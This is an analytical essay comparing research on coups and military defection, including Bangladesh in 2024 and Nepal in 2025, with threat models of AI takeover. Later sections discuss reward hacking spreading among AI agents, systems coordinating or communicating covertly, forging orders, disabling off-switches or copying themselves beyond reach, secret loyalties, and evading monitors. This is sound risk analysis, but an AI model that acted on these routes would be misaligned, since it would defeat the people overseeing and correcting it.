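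Equipment can matter as well as organisation. *How Mechanization Shapes Coups* (Choulis, Mehrl and colleagues, 2022) found that between 1979 and 2019, armies with more armoured vehicles per soldier were less likely to attempt coups. Tanks help plotters take a capital, but Choulis and colleagues argue that they also make the outcome far worse if the army fails to agree and units fight each other. That fits Singh's view of coups as coordination games rather than battles. Choulis and colleagues also consider a simpler explanation, that officers with expensive equipment may be more content.

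### Protected against coups, exposed to crowds

Dahl (2016), in *Military Defection*, found that security forces were more likely to defect during uprisings if the ruler had used a broad set of coup-proofing measures, which are meant to protect him from his own officers. According to later researchers, her explanation is that dividing the army causes grievances and makes soldiers harder to monitor.

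This does not contradict De Bruin. Coup plotters have to overcome the other forces, so rivalry between forces helps the ruler. During an uprising, resentful soldiers can join a movement that already exists, so they need much less coordination. They can also leave a distant garrison without going near the palace guard.

Dworschak (2020), in *Jumping on the Bandwagon*, seems to contradict Dahl more directly. He found that countries with more divided forces could have fewer defections. He distinguishes rulers who divide their forces out of fear from governments that do so to give each force a special task. India, for example, has a low risk of a coup but many separate forces, because it needs a conventional army to face Pakistan and lighter units to fight insurgents. Dworschak expects specialised forces to be better at putting down a revolt, so their members have less reason to think the government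 will lose.

He used a version of the campaign data that Chenoweth and Lewis (2013), in *Unpacking nonviolent campaigns*, had divided into years. It gave him 928 campaign-years from 144 campaigns in 91 countries between 1981 and 2006. Defection here means openly siding with the opposition, so standing aside does not count. He measured specialisation with the index

**2√j + Σs²**

where j is the number of separate ground forces and s is each one's share of military personnel. A country with a single force scores 3. Two equal forces score 3.33, and two forces with 90% and 10% of the personnel score 3.65. The index is higher for unequal forces because a small unit beside a large army is more likely to be a specialist than a counterweight. A score of 5 takes about five forces.

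Dworschak estimates that in a country with a very low coup risk, moving from 3 to 5 on this index reduces the chance of a defection in a given year from 76% to 14%. The other rows of the table are approximate calculations from the average coefficients he reports.

| Risk of a coup | Chance of defection at 3 | Chance of defection at 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Very low | 76% | 14% |
| Median | 41% | 16% |
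| Very high | 3% | 21% |

The drop from 76% to 14% thus applies to countries near the low end of coup risk, and the fall is much smaller at the median. At the high end the relationship reverses, in line with Dahl, though this reversal is less certain. Dworschak gives a 98% probability that the effect is negative at very low coup risk and an 83% probability that it is positive at very high risk. Treating the 3% as a forecast would be an overreading, because few countries are so extreme.

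The data also don't record whether a defection occurred in 336 of the 928 campaign-years, so the model had to estimate this. Dworschak reports that the results hold when he leaves those years out. The results weaken slightly without India, which supplies all the highest scores on the index. He also can't observe why a government divided its forces, so he infers the reason from the risk of a coup.

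Another study he discusses, by Lutscher, found that defection was most likely at low and high levels of counterbalancing and least likely in between. Moderate counterbalancing may deter disloyalty without dividing the forces enough to cause serious resentment. If the pattern holds, a straight line fitted to the data could slope up or down depending on which countries were in the sample.

Armies can also break apart when there is no crowd to join. Theodore McLauchlin studied rebellions that begin when part of an army splits off and starts a war. Inkstick Media's *Civil workshopping* reports his figures: forces outside the military accounted for 75% of cases, coups for just over 13%, and splits in the army for 11.2%. These figures probably describe how armed conflicts began. Inkstick calls them shares of armed takeovers, but its examples include Lebanon in 1976 and Syria in 2011, where the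 rebels did not quickly take over.

On that reading, soldiers who turned on the state started wars almost as often as they attempted coups. McLauchlin found such splits especially likely in personalist regimes, which are built around one leader. To prevent coups, these leaders keep officers they doubt away from the capital and stop them from speaking for the whole army. Those officers can't organise a coup, but they can quietly build support in the provinces. A division too far from the capital to join a coup can still become the core of a rebel army, so the relevant force in a long war may be close to the whole army.

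### Bangladesh in 2024 and Nepal in 2025

Two governments have fallen since the periods these studies cover. In Bangladesh, students began protesting in July 2024 against a quota of government jobs for the descendants of veterans. The police and supporters of the ruling party attacked them, and the prime minister, Sheikh Hasina, imposed a curfew and sent in the army. The UN human rights office estimated that as many as 1,400 people died between 1 July and 15 August.

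On the night of 4 August, the army chief, General Waker-uz-Zaman, and his senior officers decided that troops would not fire on civilians to enforce the curfew. Huge crowds marched on the capital the next day. Hasina left for India on a military aircraft, and the general announced her resignation on television. Three days later a civilian, the economist Muhammad Yunus, became head of an interim government.

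The army refused to act against the protesters, which left Hasina with only the police and party supporters, who had already failed to clear the streets. No army division fought for the protesters, and soldiers helped Hasina escape.

Neu (2018), a political scientist, distinguishes united defections, in which commanders withdraw the whole army's support, from fractured ones, in which only part of the army defects. She classes the defection in Bangladesh's 1990 uprising as fractured, because junior officers defected while senior ones stayed loyal. In 2024, senior commanders made the decision. Neu argues that a united army is better placed to control what follows, as in Mali in 1991, where 17 officers initially ran the transition. Bangladesh's generals had a large say in 2024 but did not take office themselves.

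In Nepal, young people protested on 8 September 2025 against corruption and a ban on social media, and police killed 19 of them. The next day crowds set fire to the parliament and the main government complex, and the prime minister, K. P. Sharma Oli, resigned that afternoon. Army helicopters had carried ministers to safety, but soldiers did not stop the arson. The army took charge of security only that night. Its chief, General Ashok Raj Sigdel, then held talks with the protesters, and on 12 September a former chief justice, Sushila Karki, became interim prime minister.

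Nepal's army also stood aside, but the evidence that this decided the outcome is weaker than in Bangladesh. Oli's government collapsed in under two days, perhaps too quickly to show whether soldiers would have obeyed an order to shoot. Oli also led an elected coalition, and an elected prime minister has less to fear from resigning than a dictator does.

Under Dworschak's definition, neither army defected, because neither openly joined the opposition while the government was still in office. Under the definition that Gates and colleagues use, Bangladesh had a very large defection. In both countries, close to 0% of the army changed sides before the government fell, but in Bangladesh close to 100% stood aside on 5 August.

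## Which parts of the comparison hold for AI systems?

Bangladesh's army stood aside in August 2024 because a few senior officers decided that it would. If copies of a single AI model did most of an army's work, a fault in the model's training could have the same effect without any officer deciding anything. But AI systems differ from soldiers in other ways too. The history is a guide to them only if four features of past coups and revolutions carry over:

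- Coordination: rebels have to act together, which soldiers find hard.
- Acquiescence: most people who take no part accept the new ruler.
- Dependence: a government can't quickly replace the people who stop working for it.
- The human veto: a ruler needs people who are able to refuse his orders.

### Copies that choose alike

A soldier who wants to rebel risks finding that nobody follows him, and he can learn little about other soldiers' plans from his own. A copy of an AI model runs less of this risk, because another copy in the same situation will probably make the same choice.

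Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, measured how well language models coordinate without communicating. They asked 301 people and 16 models 12 open questions, such as naming any city in the world. Some subjects only had to give a valid answer, while others had to match or avoid matching the answer of another subject of the same kind.

| Pair | Matches with no incentive | Matches when trying to match | Matches when trying to differ |
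|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 14% | 31% | 4% |
| Two copies of one model | 58% | 72% | 27% |
| Two different models | 36% | 52% | 8% |

The models chose 1 about 6% of the time when they only had to name a positive number, but 79% of the time when they had to match a partner, so they were not just repeating their usual answer. Most of them wrote out reasoning about which answer would stand out. The experiment used models available in November 2025, so current models may do better.

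If two randomly chosen copies give the same answer to a question 72% of the time, then between 72% and 85% of all copies give the most common answer. (The matching rate is the sum of the squares of the answers' shares, so it can't exceed the largest share or fall below that share's square.) If the most common answer were to rebel, a large majority would do so without an organiser. But at least 15% of the copies would do something else, and any of them might alert the people in charge.

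Similarity also affects how likely a plot is to stay secret. Suppose that each of 1,000 copies has a 1% chance of reporting the plot. If they decide independently, the chance that none of them reports it is about 1 in 23,000. If they all decide alike, the chance is 99%.

Choosing the same moment to rebel is much harder than naming the same city. All the copies have been obeying so far, so the obvious guess is that the others will keep obeying. Systems that are good at finding the obvious answer may therefore coordinate on loyalty. To rebel together, they would need a signal that many of them could see and would interpret in the same way, such as the outbreak of a war.

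Deployed copies also work with different instructions and information. One may be scheduling trains while another answers customers' complaints. When Ballestero and colleagues gave the models personas based on their human subjects, the models' answers shifted towards the human pattern. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) reports that models also differ in how they cooperate, both across providers and across generations. Its games include the battle of the sexes, which the two colonels were playing.

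Some writers expect very capable systems to overcome these differences. *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* argues that systems with different aims could each work out that they would all gain from conspiring, and that the others had worked it out too. They could then act as if they had struck a deal, without exchanging any messages. This requires each system to predict the others' reasoning very well, but two different models in the experiment failed to name the same city or colour almost half the time. *Why do they collude with each other* relies on the simpler possibility that widely deployed systems will find some way to communicate. That seems more likely, but messages leave traces that people can look for.

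### Do different models make the same mistakes?

If models from different makers fail together, buying from several makers gives less protection than it appears to. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Each question had three wrong answers, so random choices would have matched 33% of the time. In a second set of 349 models, wrong answers matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices.

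Models from the same company agreed more often in their errors, but accuracy mattered more. Kim and colleagues estimate that, among the 71 models, two models of average accuracy from different companies give the same wrong answer on about 60% of the questions they both get wrong. If both are one standard deviation more accurate than average, the figure rises to about 74%. Coming from the same company adds only about two percentage points. As models improve, their errors may therefore become more alike, even if the companies that make them are unrelated.

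These comparisons depend on how similar one would expect unrelated models to be. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) found that estimates of excess similarity can almost disappear when the analyst chooses a different baseline. Suppose one wrong answer to a question attracts 70% of the people who get it wrong, and the other two attract 15% each. Two people who answer independently and both get it wrong will then match 54% of the time. An analyst who assumed that all three wrong answers were equally likely would expect 33%, and would mistake the difference for excess similarity.

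A similar problem affects *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), which compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions whose answers were later known. The models' errors had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 would mean that the errors rose and fell exactly together. Some of this correlation comes from surprising events, which any forecaster would have predicted badly. For example, if three sensible forecasters each give an event a 10% chance and it happens, all three are wrong by 90 percentage points in the same direction.

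*Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) found correlations of 0.53 to 0.69 among GPT-4o, DeepSeek and Llama when they judged how past events had turned out. When DeepSeek was wrong, Llama was also wrong 77% of the time, usually because the evidence they had retrieved was ambiguous, incomplete or misleading.

There is good evidence that models share weaknesses, though the size of the effect is uncertain. Shared weaknesses are a reason to expect models to malfunction together, but two models can give the same wrong answer to a trick question without sharing a goal. No current evidence shows that deployed models share an aim to seize power.

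### How cheating spread among AI agents

Systems that start out behaving well could also learn disloyalty from one another. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied a milder problem, cheating on programming tasks, in 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents. Each agent had to solve a problem with one faulty test, which correct code could not pass. The agent could honestly submit correct code anyway or report the fault, or it could cheat by writing code designed to pass the faulty test, which its instructions forbade.

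In Vaid's experiment, only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. Vaid then placed agents in teams that shared a record of each member's earlier code, with code that passed the tests labelled as accepted. Among agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. One model's cheating rate rose from 44% with no accepted cheats in the record to 96% with one. In Granovetter's terms, most of these agents had a threshold of one.

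In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw a cheat in the record still cheated.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the work of six neighbours. Vaid set one agent in each network to cheat in every round, and also planted honest agents. Cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds where the planted honest agents stayed silent, but reached only 12% where they posted warnings that the test was faulty. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

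This resembles the way desertion spread through Assad's army in 2024, when soldiers saw others leave and followed. But cheating on a task is weak evidence about defection. The agents were still trying to finish their assigned work, and their cheating looks more like following what seemed to be permission than turning against an employer. Many cited the record's approval as their reason for copying. Even with no cheat to copy, agents working alone cheated in 30 of 68 cases when their instructions said that code which passed the tests would be accepted. Agents in teams, whose instructions left that sentence out, cheated in only 4 of 68.

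Unlike soldiers considering defection, the agents also didn't have to guess how many others would join, because a cheat worked equally well whether or not anyone else cheated. None risked execution if the others didn't join. A teammate's code also showed agents how to cheat, which may have mattered more to some of them than the encouragement of seeing a teammate do it.

The habit of cheating did not always last. When agents started a second problem in the same conversation, the cheating rate was 70% for those that had seen an accepted cheat and 32% for the rest. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on their second problem.

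Models also differed. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. But Vaid notes that other researchers found an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5, so a buyer could not count on one maker's models always being more honest.

The experiments support the narrower conclusion that developers who test their systems only one at a time could miss much of what the systems would do together. An agent that cheated 7% of the time alone could cheat 94% of the time alongside other agents, with the same training and the same rule against cheating.

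### Would people accept machines as rulers?

A small coup succeeds because most soldiers and officials do nothing to stop it. Doing nothing is usually safe for them, since the new ruler will also need an army and a civil service. AI systems that seized power might need neither, so people who would tolerate another general might fight the AI systems. Nearly everyone could also expect to lose from an AI takeover, unlike in a civil war, where some people expect to gain.

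That would make resistance more likely, but people would still have to coordinate. In an invented example, two officers can stop a takeover only if both resist. Each values a successful resistance at 3 and resisting alone, which gets him killed, at −10. If the new ruler is human, each officer values doing nothing at 0. An officer who thinks the other will resist with probability p should then resist only if 3p − 10(1 − p) is above 0, so p must be above 77%. If the new rulers are machines and each officer values doing nothing at −5, p must be above only 38%. Officers who fear machine rule need much less confidence in each other, but both still give in if each thinks the other has only a 30% chance of resisting.

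They may also not know whom they are facing. AI systems could act through people by paying them, persuading them or backing a politician who believes he is in charge. In Tunisia in 2011, Tarhouni had only a phone and his reputation, but he won the help of two other units by claiming to have orders from above. An AI system that handled an army's communications could forge orders that had the correct format and codes and appeared to come from the right commander.

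Forethought describes a related scenario in which the plotters are human. A few officials hack the AI adviser that most officers rely on, and it tells those officers, all at the same time, that the coup has wide support and has already succeeded. Private advice should have less effect than a radio broadcast, because an officer doesn't know what the others have heard. But if he knows they all use the same adviser, he can guess they have heard the same thing.

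Forged orders and false advice work best over short periods. Tarhouni's lie lasted only a few hours. A deception that lasts a day may be enough to seize a capital. Ruling a country for years through forged orders would be much harder, because the real commanders would notice orders they had not given.

Human allies who knowingly helped AI systems would be more useful. Some people might side with the systems for money or power, or because they thought the systems' cause was just. They would have reason to doubt any promised reward, since systems that kept growing stronger would have less and less need to honour the promise. Human offers to the systems have a similar weakness. *Why do they collude with each other* suggests that people are unlikely to credibly offer AI systems a large share of future resources, which gives the systems less reason to stay loyal.

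The same piece predicts that at some level of AI ability, people could no longer judge arguments about which systems were misaligned (had aims their makers did not intend). Rival groups of systems might then accuse each other of misalignment, and people who all opposed rule by machines could still fight on different sides. So the passivity that helps small coups probably applies only partly to AI takeovers. An open takeover by AI systems should meet more resistance than a colonel's coup, but a hidden one could benefit from the same confusion and passivity.

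### Switching off a workforce

The Shah could not replace his striking oil workers, because nobody else knew how to run the refineries. AI systems should be easier to replace. Training a thousand new engineers takes years, but a company can load a different model onto the same computers and run a thousand copies of it.

Forethought also proposes that autonomous weapons have remote off-switches under human control, hard-coded so that they do not depend on an AI system making the right decision. No ruler has had such a switch for his soldiers. A government could use it to disable weapons that defected. It would lose those weapons, as it loses soldiers who desert, but its enemies could not use them.

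This assumes that the switch works. Systems planning to defect would have reason to disable it first, or to copy themselves to computers it did not reach. Using even a working switch would disrupt people's lives if they had come to depend on the systems. By Forethought's figures, an AI system that runs all year works 8,760 hours, while the average American works about 1,800. Replacing one that worked at human speed would take almost five people, and there might not be enough people who still had the skills.

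The most important factor is whether a replacement can take over before reserves run out. Suppose AI systems run the food deliveries to a city whose warehouses hold enough for ten days. If a second supplier's model can take over in three days, the mayor can switch off the current systems. If the only replacements are people who would take two months to hire and train, the city would run out of food first, however reliable the off switch is. Iran's government lasted about six weeks after the strikes had cut oil output to almost its lowest point, but a hospital or an air-defence network might have only minutes.

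People will also wait longer to order a shutdown if it would do more harm. Suppose a successful takeover would do a country 100 units of harm, and a shutdown would do 10 but certainly prevent the takeover. A shutdown is worthwhile once the chance of a takeover is above 10%. If the country hands over more work to AI systems and the harm from a shutdown rises to 40, its leaders will wait until the chance is above 40%. Systems planning to defect would then have more time to prepare, even if they were no better at hiding their plans.

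A second supplier helps only if its systems don't defect too. Suppose each supplier's model has a 10% chance of a fault that would make it defect. If the faults are unrelated, the chance that both models have one is 1%. If the second model is faulty in half of the cases where the first is, the chance is 5%. If they always share faults, it is 10%, and the second supplier adds no protection. Buying from two different companies is therefore not enough. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) argues that auditors should measure how similarly models behave and check the results against actual failures.

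Nobody seems to have measured how quickly a large organisation could replace its AI systems in an emergency, or how much that would cost. As long as people control the computers and keep a working alternative, they are less dependent on AI systems than the Shah was on his oil workers. But if people lose their skills and every alternative shares the same fault, they could be more dependent than he was, because the systems might be doing the work of the army and the civil service as well as the refineries.

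### When soldiers can't refuse

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* is mainly about people who use AI systems to take power. Its argument starts from Hume's point about the emperor's guards. If a dictator replaced his soldiers and officials with AI systems that always obeyed him, nobody would be left to refuse an order. Strikes would also lose much of their force, because he could replace the strikers. Eventually he could replace even the people who had helped him.

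Forethought describes three ways this could happen. A head of state could insist that military systems put his orders first, perhaps during a crisis when nobody had time to object. The head of an AI company could make its systems secretly loyal to him, and they could pass that loyalty on to the systems they helped build, until it reached the army. Or a small group could keep the most capable systems for itself and use them to hack the army's machines or design new weapons.

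A plotter would not have to automate the whole army. Forethought says that a few battalions have been enough, and cites figures from De Bruin's book of 150 soldiers in Gabon, 60 in Dahomey and only ten in Ghana in 1981. The Gabon coup took place in February 1964, and it failed by Powell and Thyne's seven-day rule because French troops restored President Léon M'Ba within days. Forethought dates it to 1963 and calls it a success. The case shows why Forethought adds that the plotters must be able to keep other forces from intervening.

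In the coups that succeeded, the people in the other forces did not intervene. Forethought lists possible reasons, including fear of bloodshed, confusion about what was happening and the belief that the coup was popular. Machines might not hesitate for such reasons. If a government had 3,000 armed machines that were certain to defend the constitution, plotters with a few battalions could no longer count on everyone else waiting to see who won. Automation could therefore make small coups harder. It would make them easier if plotters could disable the defending machines, and Forethought warns that this might take only a few software flaws if the same AI systems had designed most of the machines.

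A ruler using obedient AI systems is a different danger from AI systems turning on their ruler, even if the two events look the same in the streets.

| | A person uses obedient AI systems | AI systems defect |
|---|---|---|
| How the systems act together | They follow the same orders | They choose alike or communicate |
| What the public faces | A human ruler | Machines, unless they hide behind people |
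| Whose disloyalty matters | The plotter's | The systems' own |
| Main protection | Systems that refuse illegal orders, and control divided among many people | Systems that accept shutdown, and independent replacements |

Coup studies apply more directly to the left-hand column, since the plotter is a person and the public may accept him as it has accepted other usurpers. But the number of soldiers he has to win over could fall to zero, and past coups provide little evidence about that case. In the right-hand column, the AI systems take the place of the disloyal soldiers, so figures on defection at least measure the right kind of event.

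A coup carried out with AI systems can lead to a takeover by those systems. A plotter may believe his systems are loyal when they are only pretending to be. Forethought thinks such a coup might succeed for a while, until the systems took power from him.

Whether a takeover by humans or by AI systems would be worse is unclear. Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* argues that if AI systems seized power, this would be strong evidence that training had failed to make them cooperative, but only moderate evidence that their values were bad. It argues that they would probably still care about things people can understand. That is a guess about systems nobody has built yet, and if it were wrong, people would already have lost control and could not correct the mistake.

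One response to the loss of the human veto is to give AI systems their own veto. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an article in the California Law Review, quotes a passage in which Anthropic compares Claude to a soldier who "might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters" and says Claude should refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. The article remarks that we usually reserve the kind of respect this comparison implies for beings with genuine moral commitments. For preventing a coup, though, the reliability of the refusal matters more than its sincerity.

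An AI system's refusal to follow orders might not be reliable. Forethought points out that AI systems will often know less about a situation than the people in it, and that someone could give them false reports or a clever legal argument. A soldier outside a parliament can see who is in the crowd, but a system that receives only a description of "armed insurgents" has to trust it or find another source. Refusals also depend on what the rules cover. A commentary from the University of Oxford notes that Anthropic's document does not explicitly mention human rights, although its 2023 version cited the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

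Refusing to join a coup is also different from defending the government against it. If every AI system in an army declined to take part in a constitutional crisis, a plotter with a few hundred human soldiers might win, much as 500 rebels did in Ghana. To prevent this, some systems would have to judge which side is legitimate and be willing to act against the plotter. A government might reasonably hesitate to let AI systems make that judgment when it also fears they will defect.

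### Chile in 1973

Few published works on AI risk compare a takeover by AI systems with one particular coup. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) does so as it looks for a historical precedent for each of six kinds of AI catastrophe. For a sudden loss of control, Chin chose the Chilean coup of 11 September 1973, in which the armed forces overthrew President Salvador Allende. The coup ended 46 years of democratic rule and began 17 years of dictatorship. Allende's coalition had increased its share of the vote from 36% in 1970 to 44% six months before the coup, but he could do little to stop the military from defecting.

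Chin's comparison is about speed, secrecy and how hard the result is to reverse. In the coup, an established system quickly lost control to a powerful group that had different aims and had planned in secret. Chin concedes that people carried out the whole coup, but finds it conceivable that a sufficiently autonomous AI system could organise something similar remotely.

The comparison is reasonable as a warning that a government can look secure, and even be gaining votes, shortly before its own forces remove it. It fits less well with the rest of Chin's scenario, in which a single superintelligent system builds drones and biological weapons and kills everyone. Such a system would not have to persuade other commanders, as Chile's plotters did, or rely on officials to run the country afterwards. Chile's generals also took over a country where more than half of the voters had just supported parties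 outside the government, and many people were willing to live under military rule.

An AI system that worked through people, as in Chin's suggestion of remote coordination, would face more of the generals' difficulties. It would have to find officers willing to act, keep them from talking and convince the rest of the army that it was too late to resist. Chile's dictatorship ended after 17 years, partly because its rulers always needed other people. The superintelligent system in Chin's scenario would not need people, and nobody would be left to restore the old government.

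## Can the historical shares be turned into a threshold for AI?

A defence minister who wants to limit how much military work AI systems do might look for a number in past coups and revolutions. She would find 5% of an army in Ghana, a mutiny equal to 0.3% of one in Tunisia, and perhaps 20–40% in Libya, where the ruler kept fighting. She can't copy any of these into a rule for AI systems, because they leave out how many soldiers stood aside and how many were too far away to matter. A conversion needs at least four quantities:

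- a, the share of time-critical capacity that AI systems run. Time-critical capacity is the work and weapons that can affect the outcome before it is settled, so it corresponds to the relevant force in a coup.
- c, the share of those systems that defects together, weighted by how much each one runs. (It has nothing to do with the c in the global game.)
- m, the share of what the defecting systems run that people can't replace in time.
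- t, the share of time-critical capacity whose loss is decisive.

A joint defection is then decisive when

**a × c × m ≥ t**

This is an illustration, not an established model, and nobody has tested it.

Comparing the number of fighters on each side gives a rough range for t, from just over 3% of the relevant force if 94% stand aside to just over half if nobody does. This range assumes that the defectors fight. If AI systems only stop working, without fighting, the government may survive a much larger loss, provided nobody attacks it in the meantime.

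### Three cases

In the first case, one model runs 30% of a country's time-critical capacity. Suppose only 80% of its copies defect, because copies with different instructions won't all make the same choice. Suppose also that people can step in quickly enough to replace half of the capacity those copies ran. The country then loses 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 12%, of its time-critical capacity.

In the second case, three unrelated models run 10% each, and only one defects, again with 80% of its copies. That makes c about 27% and the product 4%.

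In the third case, AI systems run only 5% of the capacity, but the rest depends on that 5%, which might be the network that carries every order. All of these systems defect and nobody can replace them in time, so the product is 5%.

| Case | a × c × m | t = 3% | t = 10% | t = 20% | t = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model runs 30% | 12% | Decisive | Decisive | Not decisive | Not decisive |
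| Three unrelated models run 10% each | 4% | Decisive | Not decisive | Not decisive | Not decisive |
| 5% at a single point, counted by size | 5% | Decisive | Not decisive | Not decisive | Not decisive |
| The same 5%, counted by what stops without it | 100% | Decisive | Decisive | Decisive | Decisive |

The third row is wrong because the formula adds up capacity as if each part worked on its own. If no order can get through without the network, its loss is decisive whatever t is. The minister can fix the formula by counting everything that stops when the AI systems stop, which raises a from 5% to 100%, but then she needs to know which parts depend on which others. Luttwak's airborne brigade had similar dependencies, since the absence of 30 specialists could ground 3,000 men.

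Computer networks often have such points. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty software update that disrupted businesses around the world. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that the update affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. The effects were broad because many of CrowdStrike's customers run critical services.

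*Error and attack tolerance of complex networks* studied the effect of removing nodes from networks in which a few nodes have most of the links. Removing the 5% of nodes with the most links doubled the network's diameter, a measure of how many steps separate its nodes. When the researchers removed nodes at random, the main cluster shrank slowly, and they found no threshold at which it broke apart. A network with twice the diameter still works, so this doesn't make 5% a threshold for collapse, but it does show that random malfunctions are a poor guide to the damage from AI systems that choose where to fail.

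### Half of the force or 1% of it?

The easiest mistake to make is to use a share of a whole army as t. In Luttwak's example of Portugal, half of the soldiers who could have affected a coup in Lisbon made up only 1.3% of the armed forces.

The threshold t has to be a share of time-critical capacity, because that is what a counts. The matching figure from Portugal is 50%, and the second case's product of 4% is far below it. A planner who set t at 1.3% would wrongly conclude that the second case was at about three times the limit.

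The mistake can also make a country look safer than it is. Suppose AI systems do 2% of all the work in the armed forces, but that 2% includes 60% of the air defence around the capital. With c at 80% and m at 50%, the product is 0.8% if the planner counts all the work. If air defence matters most in the first hour of a crisis, the relevant share is 60% and the product is 24%.

### Six months to replace one model

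The United States had to replace an AI supplier in 2026, which gives some idea of m. In February, Claude was the only AI model available in the US military's classified systems, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* (2026). Anthropic refused to let the military use it for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In response, the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk and ordered its staff and contractors to stop using Claude within six months.

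Air Force Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026) reported in March that dropping Claude would be hard. The head of one contractor said that certifying a replacement for military use could take 12 to 18 months. Some staff had gone back to searching large datasets by hand in Excel. Others were deliberately slow to switch because they thought Claude was better or expected the dispute to end.

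The replacement went faster than that estimate. On 10 September, the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, said that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). By his figure, m for this work was about 10% at a deadline of six months. But Michael had reason to present the change as a success. In late October, Toh and Mullins (2026) wrote in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* that it was still unclear whether the Pentagon had found an adequate replacement.

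This case is hard to compare with replacing systems that had defected. Claude kept working while staff replaced it, whereas a defecting system would stop or do damage. But nobody treated the change as an emergency, and people who feared for their lives would probably not have stalled or waited for certificates. For a deadline of a day, the case suggests only that m was high for complicated work and lower for tasks that someone could do in a spreadsheet.

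The formula also assumes that replacing a defecting system fully solves the problem. That is true of a payroll system, but if a squadron of armed drones changes sides, buying another squadron doesn't disarm the first. For weapons, m has to be the share that people can neither switch off nor defeat in time.

### Would rival systems raise the threshold?

Michael called it a mistake that the Pentagon had been "solely reliant on one model", mainly because he worried that a single supplier might fall behind its competitors. Forethought recommends using several suppliers to make it harder for anyone to build a secret loyalty into most of an army's AI systems. Rulers divide their armies for much the same reason, and coups succeed less often when the army is divided.

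Whether this would work for AI depends on t. Suppose each model independently has a 10% chance of defecting. If a single model does the work, its defection removes 12% of the capacity, as in the first case. If three models share the work equally, each defection removes 4%.

| t | Chance of a decisive defection with one model | With three unrelated models |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 10% | 27% |
| 5% | 10% | 2.8% |
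| 10% | 10% | 0.1% |
| 20% | 0% | 0% |

If t is 3%, any one of the three models can bring down the government, so splitting the work among them nearly triples the risk. If t is 5%, it takes two models, and if t is 10%, it takes all three. Splitting the work therefore reduces the risk only if the government can survive the loss of any one model.

It can also reduce m. If the two remaining models can take over half of the work that people could not replace, the loss from one defection falls from 4% to 2%, and even a t of 3% is safe against it. This requires spare computers and staff who have practised the change. De Bruin found that counterbalancing works mainly by giving some soldiers a reason to resist, so a second supplier's value may depend largely on what its systems can do when the first supplier's systems fail.

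Dividing the work among suppliers would make their failures independent only if the companies trained their models on different data, without using each other's models to write or grade it. The models would also have to run on separate computers, with separate security software and separate channels for orders. Models from different companies already share many mistakes. If there were a 5% chance that something the three suppliers' models shared would turn or disable them all at once, the chance of losing 12% would be at least 5%, or fifty times the 0.1% in the table.

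The Pentagon's new arrangement would not fully meet these conditions. Its staff can now use several companies' models, but they access more than one of them through the same platform, Palantir's Maven, which analyzes intelligence and helps choose targets. According to Air Force Times, developers had also built many of Maven's workflows with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, so Palantir had to rebuild parts of the software as well as replace the model. Even after an AI system is switched off, it can still have influence through the code it wrote. For this reason, Forethought recommends that governments use AI from several independent projects to design military systems as well as to run them.

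Users can also undo the division among AI systems by mostly choosing the same one. In Forethought's scenario of the hacked adviser, the army has several AI advisers to choose from, but most officers use the best one.

Karnofsky doubts that dividing AI systems among suppliers would help at all. In Cold Takes, he considers the objection that many companies and governments will have AI systems, which will keep each other in check. He replies that they won't if they have different goals from people and are willing to coordinate. In that case, c in the formula would be close to 100% however many suppliers there were. Even systems that had made no agreement might join once another had rebelled, for the same reasons that soldiers do.

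Division also has drawbacks. In Hamilton College's *De Bruin Book Addresses Hot Topic*, De Bruin says that dividing an army can make it less effective, cause resentment and raise the risk of civil war. Dividing work among AI models would probably also reduce effectiveness, since each additional model needs its own certification and training, and some would be worse than the best one available. Michael, however, sees an advantage in using several models, because different models suit different missions. There is no good evidence that AI systems would resent a rival, though their human users might, as Pentagon users did when they lost a tool they liked.

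The risk of civil war is harder to dismiss. If one supplier's weapons were instructed to stop another's from rebelling, a false alarm could start a battle between them even if neither had rebelled. A government could reduce this risk by requiring a person to approve any such attack, but the response might then come too late to stop a real rebellion.

### EleutherAI's 25%

The four-quantity formula takes c as given, but the share of AI systems that might defect could grow as people rely on them more. In 2026, the AI research group EleutherAI published a model of this process, written mainly by David Johnston. The model covers only the labour that builds new AI systems, not military or economic work in general.

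Johnston divides this labour into cooperative work, which helps people oversee and correct the next generation of systems, and uncooperative work, which makes that generation harder to oversee and tends to make it uncooperative too. He counts both by task, so a system that misbehaves in 5% of its tasks contributes to both.

Three processes change the uncooperative share:

- Leakage: cooperative developers, human or AI, produce some uncooperative systems by accident. The central estimate is about 6% of their output.
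- Self-propagation: uncooperative systems shape their successors. The central estimate is that they do this as effectively as cooperative ones.
- Detection and repair: monitors catch some misbehaviour and developers fix part of what the monitors catch, while uncooperative systems work on evading them.

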